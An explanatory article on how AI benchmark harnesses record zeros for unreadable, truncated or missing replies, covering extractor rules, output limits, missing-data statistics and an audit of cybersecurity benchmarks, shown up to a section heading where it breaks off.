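# AI evaluations that mistake a missing measurement for low performance

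## How can a test record a zero without measuring anything?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. In most evaluations of language models, a program sends the model questions or tasks, compares its replies with an answer key and reports the percentage it got right. A benchmark is a set of tasks and scoring rules that many testers share. Companies use benchmark scores to choose between models, and researchers and governments use them to judge how capable or dangerous a model is.

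Every such score depends on the designers' assumptions that the system will give an answer and that the answer will have a certain form and length. When one of these assumptions is wrong, the scoring program often records a zero, the same score it gives a wrong answer, even though the test hasn't measured the system's ability.

*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. The researchers showed ten models pictures from a simulated grid world and asked for a description of each scene in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that software can read. On a scale from 0 to 1, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.168 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.616. But the scoring program could read only 30 of Gemini's 144 replies, and it counted the other 114 as zeros. Gemini averaged 0.807 on the 30 readable replies. The researchers then fixed the generation and routing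 of Gemini's output and reran the unreadable items. Almost every reply was now readable, and Gemini's score rose to 0.788, above GPT-5.4's.

### The stages of an evaluation

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, divide an evaluation into five stages and write the score of a model m as a nest of functions, each working on the output of the one inside it:

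score(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Here D stands for the dataset, P for the prompt, I for inference (generating the replies), E for extraction and scoring, and A for aggregation. The harness is the software that sends the tasks to the model, collects its output and passes it to the scorer. A fault at any of the five stages can change the score even though the model hasn't changed. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found faults at all five stages.

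The dataset's designers assume that its answer key covers every form a right answer can take. If the key has "Burma" and the model writes "Myanmar", a strict comparison marks the answer wrong.

The prompt wraps each question in instructions, and the tester assumes the model will follow the intended convention. Conventions differ even for one benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collates benchmark results, compared four widely used implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. One requires a last line consisting of "Answer:" and a letter. Another tells the model to think step by step but specifies no answer format. The choice doesn't always matter much. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for OpenAI's gpt-oss, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread within the noise for a test this small.

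At the generation stage, the tester assumes that the whole reply arrives, but limits on length or time can cut it short, and so can the service that hosts the model. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open models through different hosting companies. Some hosts rejected requests because they were receiving too many. Others returned empty or truncated replies, and a few applied a lower length limit than they advertised. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and scored it as a failure if none succeeded, so that the results would reflect the hosts' faults. For its published benchmark scores, however, it clears all errors before reporting a number, except in pathological cases.

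The next step is the extractor, a rule or program that picks the final answer out of the model's text. It is often a regular expression, a pattern that text either matches or doesn't. Some evaluations instead use a judge, a language model that grades another model's output. In both cases, the designers assume that the answer will be in the place the scorer checks and in a format it accepts.

Aggregation turns the marks into one figure, usually by dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts. Averaging the marks treats every zero as an attempt that the harness measured and the model failed.

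A test can record a zero without measuring anything and without reporting an error. Suppose an extractor searches a reply for a letter from A to D, finds no match and returns an empty value. The harness compares the empty value with the right answer, C, and records a zero because the two differ. Each step has run as programmed, and the zero looks like any other zero in the file. If the harness stores a dropped connection as an empty reply, the connection error also becomes a zero. The test has failed silently, because the final average is an ordinary percentage that doesn't show that any measurements are missing.

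Testing the harness may not reveal the fault either. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) took five open models' stored replies to MMAD, a test of spotting defects in industrial products, and graded them under different rules for unreadable answers. Three of the models always replied with a clean option letter, and their scores were identical under every rule. The other two gave rambling replies, and their scores moved by 21 and 22 percentage points. A developer who tests a harness only on models like the first three will find nothing wrong with it. None of the eight benchmark papers that Hasan and Lwowski examined reported how much of its accuracy figures came from the rule for unreadable answers, so readers of the published results could not easily spot the problem either.

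### Three meanings of a zero

A zero in the results may be a real measurement, meaning that the system tried and failed. OpenAI's older model GPT-4o scored a zero of this kind in the grid-world test. All 144 of its replies were readable, but none reached 0.90, the level that Zhang and colleagues had set for a nearly complete description.

It may also mean that the system answered correctly and the scorer could not read the answer. The scoring code of ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science questions, accepts only the sentence "The answer is X." with the letter bare. Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision mostly put the letter in parentheses. Hasan and Lwowski counted 507 replies from which the scorer failed to extract an answer; 460 of them contained the parenthesised form, and none had been cut short. When they accepted both spellings, Llama's accuracy went from 0.448 to 0.743 on the very same text.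 (ScienceQA's scorer does not even enter a plain zero for an unreadable reply. It picks an option at random, so the 0.448 contained some lucky guesses.)

A test can also record a zero because the system never got to answer. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of how language models make environmental decisions under pressure, tightly limited the length of replies. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before making a choice, used up the allowed length on that reasoning. About 95% of the replies from two such models held no readable choice. A better extractor would not have helped, because the replies contained no answer. When the models could finish reasoning before being asked for their choice in a fixed format, 96% to 100% of each affected model's replies were usable.

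An answer the scorer failed to read and an answer the model never gave look the same in the score file, but they need different repairs. Re-scoring, which means grading the stored outputs again under a new rule, recovers an answer that is in the text. A missing answer needs re-generation, which means producing new outputs under new settings. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), an open contest in solving linguistics puzzles, illustrates the difference. Its scorer compares answers with the key by position, so one missing or shifted line can cause a whole row of correct items to be marked wrong. Light clean-up of the stored text, such as removing stray item labels, raised the score of one Claude Opus run from 61.0 to 75.1 and that of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, from 30.5 to 45.0, but empty answers stayed at zero.

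A model that ignores a plain instruction about format deserves a zero if the test is meant to measure whether models follow instructions, but few knowledge tests are. Berriche and colleagues examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that none included format compliance in what it was meant to evaluate. On a test of security knowledge, a zero for a misplaced bracket therefore records a formatting error that the test was not designed to measure.

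### The arithmetic

An unregistered response, in what follows, is an attempt from which the evaluation obtained no usable measurement, whatever the model could do. Suppose a model makes n attempts, the harness registers a share r of them, and the model's accuracy on the registered ones is a. It then has r × a × n successes. If the harness scores everything else as wrong and divides by all n attempts, it reports

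reported score = r × a

The share 1 − r is the invalid-response rate. If a model has a = 0.9 but the harness can read only a fifth of its replies (r = 0.2), it scores 18%. A model that answered every question and got 82% of them wrong would also score 18%, so the score alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

The formula also explains how a weaker model can outrank a better one. A model with r = 0.5 and a = 0.9 scores 45%, while a weaker model with r = 1 and a = 0.6 scores 60%. In general, a fully readable model with accuracy a₂ overtakes a better one with accuracy a₁ when the better model's registered share drops below a₂/a₁. In this example that threshold is two thirds, so losing a third of the better model's replies erases its 30-point lead.

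The grid-world results follow the formula closely, because Zhang and colleagues published both averages and counted the causes of failure separately. Five of their ten models are enough to show the effect:

| Model | Replies read, of 144 | Why the rest were lost | Mean score, all replies | Mean score, replies read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 144 | none lost | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4o | 144 | none lost | 0.223 | 0.223 |
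| Kimi K2.5 | 72 | cut off | 0.210 | 0.420 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30 | unreadable format | 0.168 | 0.807 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | connection or service errors | 0.099 | 0.226 |

For Gemini 3 Flash, r is 30/144, or 0.208, and 0.208 × 0.807 gives the reported 0.168. GPT-4o ranks second of the five models when lost replies count as zeros and last when they are excluded. Neither ranking is reliable. The last column compares models on different subsets of the pictures, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate for the full set.

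### Whether the missing responses differ from the rest

What the evaluator would like to know is the accuracy over all attempts, had every one of them been registered. Call b the accuracy the model would have shown on the unregistered ones. The figure wanted is then

r × a + (1 − r) × b

and b is unknown. Scoring missing responses as wrong amounts to setting b to 0. Leaving them out of the denominator amounts to setting b equal to a. With r = 0.2 and a = 0.9 the two conventions report 18% and 90% for the same model, and which is nearer the truth depends on why the responses are missing.

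Statisticians have standard terms for the ways data can go missing. Rubin (1976) asked in *Inference and Missing Data* under what conditions an analyst may ignore the process that caused the data to be missing. Rubin (1975) had first issued the paper as a research bulletin of the Educational Testing Service, an American organisation that designs examinations. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* uses a weighing scale to explain Rubin's three categories, whose names its title abbreviates.

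Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of going missing. For example, a scale's batteries run out and some weights are lost by chance. In an AI evaluation, the same thing happens when an overloaded server drops requests regardless of their content. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) gives slow connections and exceeded rate limits as examples. Here b is about equal to a, and leaving out the missing results makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

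A weaker condition, confusingly called "missing at random", requires the chance of a missing value to be equal only within groups that the analyst can identify from the recorded data. For example, a scale may fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, and someone has recorded the surface. The hosting company may play the same role in AI evaluations, since the rate-limit errors in Epoch AI's experiment clustered at particular hosts. An evaluator can spread questions over several hosts and log which host handled each one. The evaluator can then compute each host's accuracy on the answered questions and average the results, weighted by the number of questions sent to each host. This works if the failures within each host are unrelated to the questions.

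Data are missing not at random if neither condition holds, for instance if the chance of a gap depends on the value that would have filled it, as when the scale fails more often under heavy objects. A limit on reply length can have this effect. Hard questions call for longer reasoning, so the limit removes mostly replies to hard questions, on which the model would have been wrong more often. Then b is lower than a, and the accuracy on registered replies overstates the model's overall accuracy. A safety filter may bias the result the other way if it blocks questions on a dangerous subject that the model knows well. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework* classes safety refusals as completely random failures in one place but associates safety triggers with patterned failures elsewhere. The latter is more plausible, because whether a filter blocks a question depends on the question's content.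 The same paper simulates an extreme case by deleting only incorrect answers. Here b is exactly 0, so scoring the gaps as wrong, which is usually crude, gives the correct result.

Evaluators can partly check whether answers are missing at random. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own knowledge, tests whether unreadable replies and connection failures are related to the model, the subject, the difficulty of the question and the length of the response. The tests suggest that the missing answers are not completely random. In one experiment, connection failures alone removed 28% of the data. The main result of that experiment, a fall in one error measure between two test conditions, was 72.9% when the missing answers were dropped and 55.5% when they were counted as incorrect.

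Such checks can rule out complete randomness, but they cannot distinguish the other two categories without the missing answers. Zhang and colleagues in effect obtained these answers by running Gemini again. After the repair, Gemini's average over readable replies was about 0.79, compared with 0.81 before, so the lost replies had probably been nearly as good as the others, with b close to a. The original score of 0.168 was too low by more than 0.6.

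### How other fields record the event

Engineers who test fingerprint readers and face scanners have for decades had a name for attempts the system fails to register. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) separates matching errors from capture errors. The failure-to-enrol rate is the proportion of people for whom the system cannot produce a repeatable stored template, either because they lack the required feature or because the image is too poor. The failure-to-acquire rate is the proportion of later transactions in which the system cannot capture a good enough image. The false non-match rate is the probability that the system fails to match a person's sample with that same person's template, and it covers only comparisons that took place.

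Mansfield and Wayman also show how the rates combine. For a system that compares each sample with one template and accepts on a single match, and leaving aside a term for systems that sort templates into bins, the rate at which it turns away legitimate users is

false reject rate = FTA + (1 − FTA) × FNMR

where FTA is the failure-to-acquire rate and FNMR the false non-match rate. Subtract both sides from 1 and the right-hand side becomes (1 − FTA) × (1 − FNMR), which is r × a under other names. The reason for publishing the parts and not just the product is practical. A vendor who tightens quality control on images will see fewer matching errors and more failures to acquire, and a buyer who sees only the matching errors will think the device has improved. The current international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), likewise lists failure-to-enrol and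 failure-to-acquire rates alongside false positives and false negatives.

School testing researchers draw a different distinction, between items a student skipped and items the student never reached. *Omitted and Not-Reached Items in Mathematics* (Koretz, Lewis and colleagues, 1993) examines both patterns in the 1990 round of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main national survey of what American pupils know. NAEP's rules, set out in the National Center for Education Statistics' *Treatment of Missing Responses in NAEP*, usually treat unanswered items at the end of a block as not reached and handle them as though the student had never seen them. A skipped multiple-choice item earns the credit that a blind guess would earn on average, for example a quarter of a point with four options. The treatment of not-reached items slightly biases the results when faster students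 are also abler.

The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023), on the international test of 15-year-olds, adds a category that AI evaluators will recognise. A response is "off-task" if the student did not answer in the expected way, for instance by marking two options where only one was allowed. PISA counts off-task and skipped items as incorrect and excludes items the student did not reach. It also classifies an item as not reached if the item malfunctioned or the human grader's code is missing, so that a fault in the test does not count against the student. The two programmes treat skipped items differently, but each has written down its rule, so a critic who disagrees can recompute the results under another.

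An extractor failure also affected NAEP's 2025 long-term trend assessments in the United States, where the machines that scan paper booklets recorded an unusual number of missing answers. NCES's *Results from Additional Quality Control Procedures to Capture Missing Student Responses* explains that some pupils had ticked, crossed or circled the ovals instead of filling them in. Human coders reviewed every booklet in which more than 10% of the multiple-choice answers were missing. Among 13-year-olds, they recovered 17% of the reading answers they reviewed and 13% of the mathematics answers. Average scores did not change significantly because only 6% to 11% of all answers had been missing, whereas the harness in the grid-world test had lost 79% of Gemini's answers.

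## How does a correct answer in the wrong format become a wrong answer?

An extractor has the same weakness as the machines that scanned the NAEP booklets. If a correct answer isn't where the extractor searches, or isn't in the form it searches for, the model gets no credit.

Many older tests avoided the problem by not having the model write anything. The tester adds "Answer:" after the question and compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. This method, called log-probability scoring, always yields a letter. But it doesn't suit a model that reasons in writing first, because the answer may come hundreds of words later. Evaluators now commonly let models write freely, which tends to improve their answers, and then search the text for the final answer.

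### What extractors look for

The simplest extractor searches for a fixed phrase. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) used 18 patterns that they had tuned on samples of real replies. The patterns include "Answer: A", "Answer: (A)" and "correct answer is A.", and the program tries them in order and keeps the first match. A reply such as "Option B fits best" matches none of them, so the program returns nothing.

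Other extractors take the first option letter they find. SECURE, a set of cybersecurity tests, came without an extractor, so Berriche and colleagues reconstructed one that works this way. One question asks in which incident attackers used a rogue master device to control emergency systems. Primus-Merged, a model specialised for cybersecurity, began its reply by copying out the options, and the extractor took the A from "A) Maroochy Water Breach", although the right answer was B. On 950 of the 1,072 questions in that task, the model gave an explanation or a copied list instead of a bare option, and it scored 48 percentage points below its peers. This fault is harder to notice than a failed phrase search because the data still contain a letter for every question, though the model may not have chosen it.

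Since conclusions usually come at the end, many extractors read a reply backwards or look only at its last line. Two of the audited benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, require a CVSS vector, a standard code for the severity of a software flaw. AthenaBench's extractor reads the final line, while CTI-Bench's takes the last code anywhere in the reply. In one case Primus-Merged gave the correct code and then added irrelevant text about a course unit, so only CTI-Bench's rule found the answer. When Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same stored replies, the results differed in 30.4% of the cases where at least one rule found a code. For Primus-Merged the figure was 96.5%.

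Exact match compares the whole reply with the answer key, so "Marcy Playground was formed first." is marked wrong if the key has "Marcy Playground". Prefix match is slightly more lenient because it accepts any reply that begins with the right answer. A judge can score almost any wording, but it makes its own mistakes.

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, show how several rules treat a single reply from the Chinese model Qwen3-32B:

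- A strict phrase search found nothing.
- A longer list of phrases matched a sentence in the middle of the model's reasoning. It missed the final statement, where typesetting commands surrounded the answer.
- A rule written for a specially requested format found the final answer, but the model had given the text of the option instead of its letter.
- A rule that takes the last single capital letter returned the "C" of a unit of measurement.
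- A search for a bracketed letter near the end found the right one.

On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the five models in the study scored between 0.0% and 3.3% with the strict phrase search and between 63.1% and 91.9% with the longer list of phrases.

### A missing underscore and a deleted decimal point

A one-character difference in format can cause every answer to be marked wrong. In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) retrained a small language model that reads security logs and names the type of threat and its severity. The training examples label the threat field "THREAT_TYPE", but the model wrote "Threat Type". The program that extracted the answers ignored capitalization but required the underscore, so it found no threat type in any of the 50 test replies, and the model scored 0%. With a more tolerant extractor, the same replies scored 76%.

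The severity field serves as a control because "severity" has no space or underscore, so both extractors could read it. Severity accuracy was 58% under each, which makes the model an unlikely cause of the zero. The underscore may not explain all of the 76-point difference, though. The tolerant extractor also maps detailed answers to broader categories, such as a specific type of SQL injection to "SQL injection", and some answers may have needed that step as well. It is also unclear how the original system scored under its own extractor. Its developers had reported 68%, but Garware and Zisad's replication of their extractor gave the retrained model zero.

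In LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, the fault lies in how the scorer reads numbers. One task asks for the tax that a person owes and tells the model to state the amount first. The scorer deletes every full stop from the reply before it looks for a whole number, so $259,487.13 becomes 25,948,713, a hundred times too large. It accepts an amount p for a reference answer r if

|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1

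which allows an error of about 10%. The formula has a second fault. If the correct tax is zero, the condition becomes |10p − 1| < 0.1, and no whole number satisfies it, not even zero.

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, corrected the scorer and regraded the stored replies of three models. Of 96 answers from each model, the original scorer had accepted 8 from Haiku 5.5, 9 from GPT6 Luna and 8 from Gemma 4 31B. Keeping the decimal point raised these numbers to 87, 83 and 84, and allowing zero added the four zero-tax cases for each model. Luna moved from first to last, but the differences are small and Xiao and Cai don't treat either order as a stable ranking. The models had followed the prompt and lost most of the points because they included the cents in their answers.

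### The audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Each of these cases concerns one scorer, but Berriche and colleagues looked for such faults across the field of cybersecurity. Their audit covers ten models and eight benchmarks, which contain 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. Two of the models are commercial (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four are general models with downloadable weights, and four are specialised for cybersecurity. They chose this field partly because scoring faults are easy to observe there. Many answers are codes with a fixed structure, and public databases list the correct ones.

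The documentation for eight benchmarks was compared with the released software on nine settings each, including the prompt template, the length limit and the extraction rule. The documentation left 36 of the 72 settings undefined and contradicted the software on eight more. Anyone repeating the tests from the documentation alone could not reliably reproduce those 44 settings.

They then looked for failure modes, which they define as recurring features of the procedure that can change a score without any change in the model's ability. They found 15 and checked each benchmark for all of them. They observed 34 of the 120 possible pairings of failure mode and benchmark, with at least two in every benchmark.

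The strength of the evidence depends on the method. Re-scoring isolates a grading fault exactly, while re-generation captures every effect of a new setting on the replies. Where neither gave a clean comparison, Berriche and colleagues compared the affected model with the median of the unaffected ones. This peer gap is the weakest of the three measures because some of it may reflect a real difference in performance.

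| Stage | Failure mode | How they estimated the effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Nearly all questions test one kind of ability | Inspection | Over 95% of questions, in five benchmarks |
| Dataset | The answer key is wrong | Checks against security sources | 238 of 998 suspicious questions |
| Prompt | A placeholder disrupts the reply | Peer gap | 90.9 points |
| Prompt | The instruction conflicts with the question | Inspection of replies | One letter given on 33.0% of questions that needed several |
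| Prompt | The template doesn't suit the model | Peer gap | 48 points |
| Inference | A stop signal ends the reply too early | Re-generation | 85.9 points |
| Inference | The length limit is too low for the service | Re-generation | 81 points |
| Inference | The randomness settings differ from the paper's | Re-generation | 40 points |
| Extraction | Extractors disagree | Re-scoring | 79.7 points |
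| Extraction | Unreadable replies drop out of the denominator | Re-scoring | 99.8 points |
| Extraction | Similar tasks use opposite scales | Re-scoring | 5 ranks |
| Extraction | The style of prompt moves the answer | Re-generation | 40 points |
| Aggregation | Option probabilities and written answers disagree | Both methods on the same questions | 40.9 points |
| Aggregation | Similar tasks give credit by different rules | Re-scoring | 70 points |
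| Aggregation | Scores with different denominators are combined | Re-scoring | 90.5 points |

Most of these figures are extremes. For instance, disagreement between extractors affected eight of the ten models and moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median effect was 1.3 points. A strict extractor lowers a typical model's score only slightly, though it can remove almost all of it in some cases.

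CyberMetric's prompt specifies the answer format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Four models failed to give usable answers to most of the 500 questions. Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of them, and Primus-Nemotron returned nothing on 401. Google's Gemma-4 copied the placeholder on 404, sometimes repeating "ANSWER: X" until it reached the length limit. Primus-Merged continued writing the instructions on 343. The extractor accepts only a letter from A to D after "ANSWER:", so it found no answer in these cases, and the scorer marked the questions wrong. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0%, compared with a median of 91.9% for the unaffected models.

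Re-scoring the rejected replies could not help, because none of them contained an answer. Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder and reran the models with standardised settings, and the four scored between 85.2% and 95.2%. The placeholder may not have been the only cause, because the new settings also made these models write at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would by itself have prevented empty replies.

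Randomness in how a model chooses its words can also change its score. The released CyberMetric software effectively makes a model choose its most probable next token every time, and Primus-Merged scored 17.2% this way. With the same prompt and the more random setting that CyberMetric's paper describes, it scored 57.2%. On one question, it continued the instruction text under the first setting but wrote the correct answer, "ANSWER: A", under the second.

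RedSage-Bench applies three extraction rules to the same replies, and its developers don't say which result is official. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match, because it often gave the right letter first and then continued in prose. GPT-5.4 scored 90.7% under both. The choice of rule can also change how models rank. Of two specialised models, Foundation-Sec scored 79.1% under both rules, while RedSage-Qwen3 scored 10.8% under exact match and 86.0% under prefix match.

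Going back to log-probability scoring would not solve the problem, because which method gives the higher score depends on the model. On the same benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the scorer compared the probabilities of the options and 45.7% when it extracted a written answer. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% with the first method and 85.9% with the second.

### What happens to the rankings

Berriche and colleagues also ran every model through a common harness, which standardised the nine settings wherever the task allowed and used GPT-5.4 as the judge. Of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4 moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven ranks on all eight benchmarks.

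The rankings changed most on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions. Specialised cybersecurity models held the top three places in the original ranking. Under the common harness, none of them ranked higher than sixth, and Primus-Nemotron fell from first to eighth. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.47, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. It was 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks. A company that had picked a specialised model from the original MMLU-CS ranking might well have picked the wrong model.

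With only 100 questions, scores on MMLU-CS are uncertain by up to 7.5 points either way, but the large changes in rank are still unlikely to be due to chance. Berriche and colleagues randomly resampled the questions 5,000 times, and every change of three or more ranks kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples.

A more obvious worry is bias, since GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the models tested. To check for this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the stored replies of the nine models other than itself, including GPT-5.4, on 22 of the tasks. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of the verdicts, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher under its own grading than under Claude's. Human annotators also checked 120 deliberately difficult cases and found GPT-5.4's verdict correct in 113.

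Extractors don't explain all of this reshuffling, because the common harness also changed how the models generated their replies. When Berriche and colleagues separated the two effects, the new replies caused more reordering than the new extraction method on five of the eight benchmarks. Extraction mattered more on SECURE, CyberMetric and, by a small margin, MMLU-CS.

An extraction rule can also put a larger model below a smaller one from the same family. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied automatic improvement of an agent's scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and loop of actions around the model. They ran each of 300 questions 128 times from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from more than one text. By exact match, Qwen3-32B had a lower average score than Qwen3-8B, a model a quarter of its size. The larger model had often answered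 in sentences. For example, "The player is a right-back for Liverpool." scored zero because the reference answer was "right-back". When Kim and colleagues instead accepted any reply that contained the reference answer and that a judge confirmed as correct, the larger model scored higher than the smaller one.

Kim and colleagues found a similar reversal on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. Some AppWorld tasks require only an action. The original scorer fails an agent that carries out the action perfectly but also returns an unrequested answer. Under this rule, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ranked below the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. When they changed the rule to ignore the unrequested answer if every check on the state of the apps passed and the code ran without errors, the larger model ranked higher.

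Kim and colleagues describe the original HotpotQA ranking as counterintuitive. That was a good reason to read the replies, but it would have been a poor one for changing the scorer, since anyone who adjusts a scorer until the bigger model wins will always find that bigger models are better. The rejected replies are better evidence that the scorer was at fault, because anyone can check that they state the right answer.

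The same problem can distort attempts to improve an agent, because a program that searches for scaffolds with higher exact-match scores can raise the score just by getting the model to answer briefly. Kim and colleagues repeated their optimisation with the corrected scorers to rule this out as the source of their main findings. The gains still shrank as they allowed more attempts per task, and on the hardest tasks the improved scaffolds still trailed models that were larger or used more reasoning.

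### How well extractors agree with human readers

Comparing extractors with one another shows that they disagree, but not which one is right. Molfese and colleagues asked people to do the extraction. They gave questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of a widely used general knowledge test, to eight small models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Four annotators then read 1,000 replies and recorded the option that the model had chosen, or that it had given no valid answer. Agreement here is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It is multiplied by 100, so that 100 is perfect:

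| Method | Free reply | Step-by-step reasoning | Required format | Worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 phrase patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Log-probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder-Llama | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Qwen | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| A second human | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The two xFinder programs are language models that other researchers trained to extract answers. When the prompt requires a format, every method except log-probabilities does almost as well as a person. When the model reasons step by step, the patterns fall almost 13 points short of human agreement, and the xFinder models fall about 7 points short. People have little trouble reading these replies, so most of the difficulty comes from the extractors.

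Requiring a format makes replies easier to read, but it can hide a little of what a model can do. When Molfese and colleagues measured accuracy with xFinder, models scored 1.7 points higher on the whole test when they could answer freely than when they had to follow a format. The difference was 2.5 points in science and mathematics, but it was negligible in the humanities, where the questions mostly call for recall. These were small models limited to 512 tokens per reply, so the size of the trade-off may be different for today's best models.

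Model-based extractors also systematically make the opposite error, extracting answers that aren't there. Molfese and colleagues noticed that xFinder often returned a letter where the annotators had seen no valid answer. In some of these replies the reasoning supported one option and the conclusion named another, while in others the model had argued for several options in turn. The researchers built 1,000 examples of each kind. xFinder-Llama recognised as invalid 1.9% of the contradictory replies and 10.9% of those with several answers, and xFinder-Qwen did worse on both.

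Sometimes the extractor answers the question itself. Molfese and colleagues wrote replies that committed to no option and paired them with questions from ARC, a school science test. With one such reply, the extractor xFinder-Llama returned a letter for 67.6% of the questions, and 82.3% of those letters were correct. A tested model that gave this reply would have got credit for the extractor's correct answers.

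General-purpose judges can be biased towards one verdict. Jo and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts on TriviaQA, a test of open trivia questions, with human verdicts on samples of 100 answers. Qwen3-32B rejected 43 of the 51 answers that people considered correct, while DeepSeek's R1-Llama-8B accepted 64 of the 70 that people considered wrong. The judges in the cybersecurity audit agreed closely, which shows that a judge can be reliable, but an evaluator has to check each judge on the task it will grade.

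Jo and colleagues propose giving the tested model its own reasoning back, followed by "Answer:", and recording its short reply. On MMLU, the full version of the general knowledge test, this raised Qwen3-32B's score from 82.1%, its best under any extraction rule, to 87.1%. In a sample of 300 replies where the two methods disagreed, human readers agreed with the regenerated answer far more often than with the extracted one. However, the model can use the extra step to reach an answer it had not yet given. This helps when the reasoning was incomplete, but it also means that the test measures two rounds of work.

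### Is following a format part of the skill?

A serious objection to all of this is that a model has failed to follow instructions if it writes a paragraph when the prompt asks for a bare letter. Much of the software that uses language models processes their output automatically and can't interpret a badly formatted reply. A security team whose program searches for "THREAT_TYPE" would have received nothing useful from Garware and Zisad's model, and 0% would have fairly described the performance of the model and program together. The test also seems fair because it applies the same rule to every model.

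The objection holds for a test of instruction following, or of output that other software must read, and Berriche and colleagues accept that such a test would need a stricter scorer than theirs. But none of the eight benchmarks they audited is meant to test either, and people read the scores as measures of cybersecurity knowledge and reasoning. Someone who sees Primus-Merged at 0.3% will conclude that it knows nothing about security, when the problem is that its answers are too wordy.

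A strict extractor can also fail to measure whether a model followed instructions. Gemma-4 wrote "ANSWER: X" because the prompt told it always to answer in that form. It misunderstood the instruction, but it followed the wording more literally than the models that scored well. The models in LegalBench put the amount first, as asked, and still lost the points. Scores like these mostly reflect how the tester wrote the prompt or the scorer, so they are weak evidence of whether a model follows instructions in general.

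A comparison can be unfair even when the same rule applies to every model, because the rule may happen to match the way some models format their answers. Garware and Zisad's extractor could read one of the two fields only because that field's name was a single word. Formatting faults are also often easy to fix. The security team could change one line of its program and get a model that identifies the threat in about three quarters of cases. A model that couldn't recognise the threats would need much more work, but both would have scored zero.

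The most generous extractor is not necessarily the best one. On a CTI-Bench task, Meta's Llama-3.3 named the correct type of software weakness early in its reply, then contradicted itself repeatedly and never settled on an answer. A rule that accepts any mention of the correct answer would have given it credit. The judge recorded no answer and marked the question wrong. That seems right, because a user would not have known what to believe.

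When both knowledge and format matter, a tester can report separately how often the answer was right and how often it came in the requested form. The two RedSage-Bench figures for Primus-Merged come close to this. A buyer could expect about 80% correct answers if their software reads only the first letter of each reply, but almost none if it needs the letter and nothing else.

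## What happens when the output stops before the answer?

No extractor can find an answer if the reply ended before the model gave one. Two ordinary settings can cause this. One is the output limit, the maximum number of tokens the model may produce in one reply. The other is a stop sequence, a string of characters that ends the reply as soon as the model writes it.

Both settings suit models that answer at once. If a test wants a letter from A to D, a limit of five tokens is plenty, and stopping at the first line break discards any chatter after the letter. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens, and then a marker that closes the reasoning, before they give the answer. Usually one limit b covers both parts:

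reasoning tokens + answer tokens ≤ b

If the reasoning alone reaches the output limit b, the output ends before the answer. The same happens if a stop sequence appears in the reasoning, which is very likely when the stop sequence is a line break.

### A line break and a five-token limit

The cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues contains a case of each kind, each affecting only one of its ten models. RedSage-Bench's released software ends every reply at the first line break. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 writes a line break at the start of its reasoning, so the harness received empty replies and the model scored 0.0% on all five tasks.

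To fix the evaluation, Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, allowed enough tokens for the reasoning to finish, and deleted the reasoning before extracting the answer. Qwen3.6 then scored between 81.4% and 90.1% on the five tasks, averaging 85.9%. Removing the stop sequence alone might not have been enough, because a low token limit could still have cut off the reasoning later, and the extractor could have taken a letter from the reasoning instead of the final answer.

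SecEval uses a five-token output limit and a prompt instructing the model to reply with letters only. Berriche and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which accepts no limit below 16, so the service rejected all 2,189 requests and the model generated no tokens. The harness saved the error messages as replies, and the extractor searched them for letters from A to D. A few of the letters it found happened to match the answer key, which produced a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

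### How the score rises with the limit

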